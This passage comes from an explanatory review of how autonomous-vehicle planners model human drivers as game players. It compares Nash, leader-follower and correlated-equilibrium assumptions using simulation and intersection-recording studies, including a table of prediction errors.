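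Camera images can help before the other car has done anything informative. In a simulation where trucks could not turn left, adding images reduced collisions with left-turning cars from 1.73% to 0.58%.

In all these tests, the other car computed its actions by solving the same kind of Nash game that the network assumes. The results therefore show the benefit of accounting for uncertainty about goals, but not how well the method would work with a driver who plays a different game.

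### Does an inverse game remove the bias from influence?

An inverse game removes part of the bias because it attributes the driver's speed partly to the robot's actions. It doesn't infer that a driver enjoys going slowly just because the robot kept slowing them down. But it can't compensate for recordings in which the robot always moved over by the same amount. It also assumes that drivers correctly predict what the robot will do, so the inferred reward would still be wrong for a driver who expected a larger intrusion than the robot made.

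Assuming the wrong type of equilibrium adds another error. Suppose the driver leads, as in the second row of the first table, so the recordings show a = 0.3 and v = 0.9. Engineers who assume a Nash equilibrium use the condition v = 1 − s·a and get s = 0.333 instead of 0.5. They conclude that the driver cares half as much about making room as about keeping up their speed, when the driver cares equally about both.

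The opposite mistake is just as large. If the two cars are in a Nash equilibrium but engineers assume that the driver is leading, they will overestimate how much the driver cares about making room by a factor of two.

Both wrong models fit the recordings exactly, because the robot chooses its best response to the driver's speed in either case. Recordings of robots that are more or less eager to merge would not reveal the mistake, because changing the 1.5 in the robot's reward still gives a leading driver's speed of 1 − a/3, which is also what a Nash driver with s = 0.333 would choose.

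Fitting the driver's behaviour next to a robot that doesn't react to them would recover the correct s = 0.5. A driver who leads goes faster than their best response only because this makes the robot stay further out. Going faster has no such effect on a car that follows a script, so the driver keeps to their best response, 1 − 0.5a. Sadigh's scripted cars were therefore better for measuring what people want, though they could not show how people treat a car that reacts.

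Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, simulated two drivers who each choose to go or wait, to measure the effect of assuming the wrong equilibrium. They generated data from a correlated equilibrium, in which something like a traffic light privately recommends an action to each driver, and neither gains by disobeying. They then tried to recover the known reward weights with three methods. Two correctly assumed a correlated equilibrium, while the third assumed that each driver keeps responding to the other's last action, choosing better responses more often (a logit response).

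With 2,000 samples from the traffic game, the new correlated-equilibrium method had an average error of 0.017 in the weights, compared with 0.043 for the logit method. Assuming the wrong equilibrium therefore made the error about two and a half times as large. But ICE, an older correlated-equilibrium method, had an error of 0.111 despite assuming the right one, so the choice of estimation method can matter more than the choice of equilibrium.

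In a simpler game, the logit method's error was 0.155 with 500 samples, 0.433 with 1,000 and 0.131 with 2,000. The 0.433 error is very large, since the true weights were all between 0.3 and 0.7. Part of that error may come from scale, because the method also estimates a rationality number that multiplies the weights.

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues report that when the drivers had no signal to coordinate them, the correlated-equilibrium methods no longer fitted well, while the logit method predicted 72.6% of decisions correctly. All the drivers in these experiments were simulated, so the results show the harm a wrong assumption can do, but not which assumption suits real drivers.

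### Which game do real drivers play?

*Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) points out that researchers usually choose the game's structure first, then use driving data to set its parameters or measure its performance. A good result shows that the chosen game can fit the data, but a different game might fit just as well.

In Song's cut-in study, for example, the driver who might cut in is a leader who predicts how the other driver will respond. In the basic version, the other driver values yielding and keeping their speed equally, so their choice is random. The next version gives them a real choice, and its precision is higher. In both versions, though, the predicted response has no effect on the decision to cut in, so the improvement must come from the features that Song added at the same time rather than from the better game.

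The physics-based model in that study does let the value of a lane change depend on how the other driver responds, and it performed worse. But it also uses different features, so the study compares ways of scoring a cut-in and does not show whether drivers anticipate each other.

Khakpour and colleagues provide a better test. They used recordings of evening rush-hour traffic at four intersections in Washington, D.C., and fitted ten parameters to each of 819 vehicles, including preferred speed and reaction delay. They compared three versions of their model with identical costs and physics:

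- In the Nash version, every driver minimises their own cost and anticipates the others.
- In the independent version, every driver minimises their own cost but treats the others' paths as fixed predictions.
- In the cooperative version, all drivers minimise the total cost together.

They also tested an earlier maximum entropy IRL model and SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with hand-written rules. Each model predicted a vehicle's path over about eight seconds, given its starting state and route but not how far it would travel. To predict each group of vehicles, they estimated the parameters from the other vehicles. The table gives the average position error in metres.

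| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 with another vehicle nearby | 298 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| IRL | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The Nash version beat the independent one by 0.47 metres when another vehicle was nearby, but by only 0.07 metres otherwise, as we would expect if drivers anticipate each other. This is fairly strong evidence because the two versions differ only in how they connect the drivers. The comparison with IRL is weaker evidence about game structure, because the Nash version's advantage was almost the same with another vehicle nearby (0.93 metres) as without one (0.94 metres). Most of that advantage must have another cause, possibly that the IRL model used a single reward for everybody while the Nash version used different parameters for different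 manoeuvres.

The benefit of anticipation was also small, reducing the error by about 6% when another vehicle was nearby. Most of the remaining error was in timing, partly because the dataset doesn't record when the traffic lights changed. In a separate test on 96 other vehicles, the models were given each vehicle's final position, and none of the differences in position error was significant.

The recordings contained few close conflicts, the situations that matter most for a merging robot. The model predicted that vehicles on crossing paths would typically stay 9 to 13 metres apart, but its penalty for conflicts has a radius of only 3 metres, so the data could not determine the penalty's weight. When Khakpour and colleagues used the model to simulate 93 much tighter conflicts, 43% ended in a collision. Setting two weights by hand reduced this to 12%, and a stiffer penalty for contact eliminated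 the rest.

Other researchers doubt that any equilibrium describes drivers well. Sarkar writes in a University of Waterloo thesis that people in real traffic rarely choose the action a model computes as best. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* adds that even models of imperfect rationality may leave out distraction, confusion and rule-breaking. Khakpour and colleagues use Nash equilibrium to compute who goes first, but do not claim that drivers solve games. They also cite evidence that drivers in recorded interactions sometimes respond simultaneously and sometimes in turn, which would mean that no single game structure suits every encounter.

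### How could someone defend the best-response model?

A defender of Sadigh's model could point out that Khakpour and colleagues did not test it. In their independent version, nobody takes account of how the others will react, whereas in Sadigh's model the driver responds to the robot's actual plan and the robot takes this response into account. A leader–follower version like this might have done as well as the Nash version, or better.

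The defender could also argue that the choice of game makes little difference over a short horizon. All three versions fitted the training data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.00, 1.03 and 1.05 metres. The Nash version was more accurate only when the models predicted several seconds of driving by vehicles they had not been fitted to. A robot that replans ten times a second can correct small errors before they build up.

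A best-response planner also doesn't have to choose between equilibria. It normally predicts a single response to each plan, whereas a Nash planner has to guess which car the driver thinks will go first. The robot can make its prediction more likely to come true by moving over early and visibly. A driver who believes that the robot won't change course has no reason to try to influence it, and their best response is to make room.

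This last argument is the weakest, because a safe robot has to brake if the driver doesn't make room, so it can't fully commit. The people in Sagheb and colleagues' simulator also learned to get past a robot that planned as a leader. The argument about short horizons is stronger, but it doesn't apply to a whole merge. Fisac and colleagues' robot collided in a difficult merge when its planner included the influence term, even though each detailed plan covered only half a second.

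To settle the matter, researchers could give a leader–follower model and a Nash model the same cost functions, fit both to recordings of tight merges, and compare their predictions for new drivers. Some of the merging cars should follow a preset path whatever the driver does, because otherwise models with different equilibria and different rewards could fit the recordings equally well, as in the running example.
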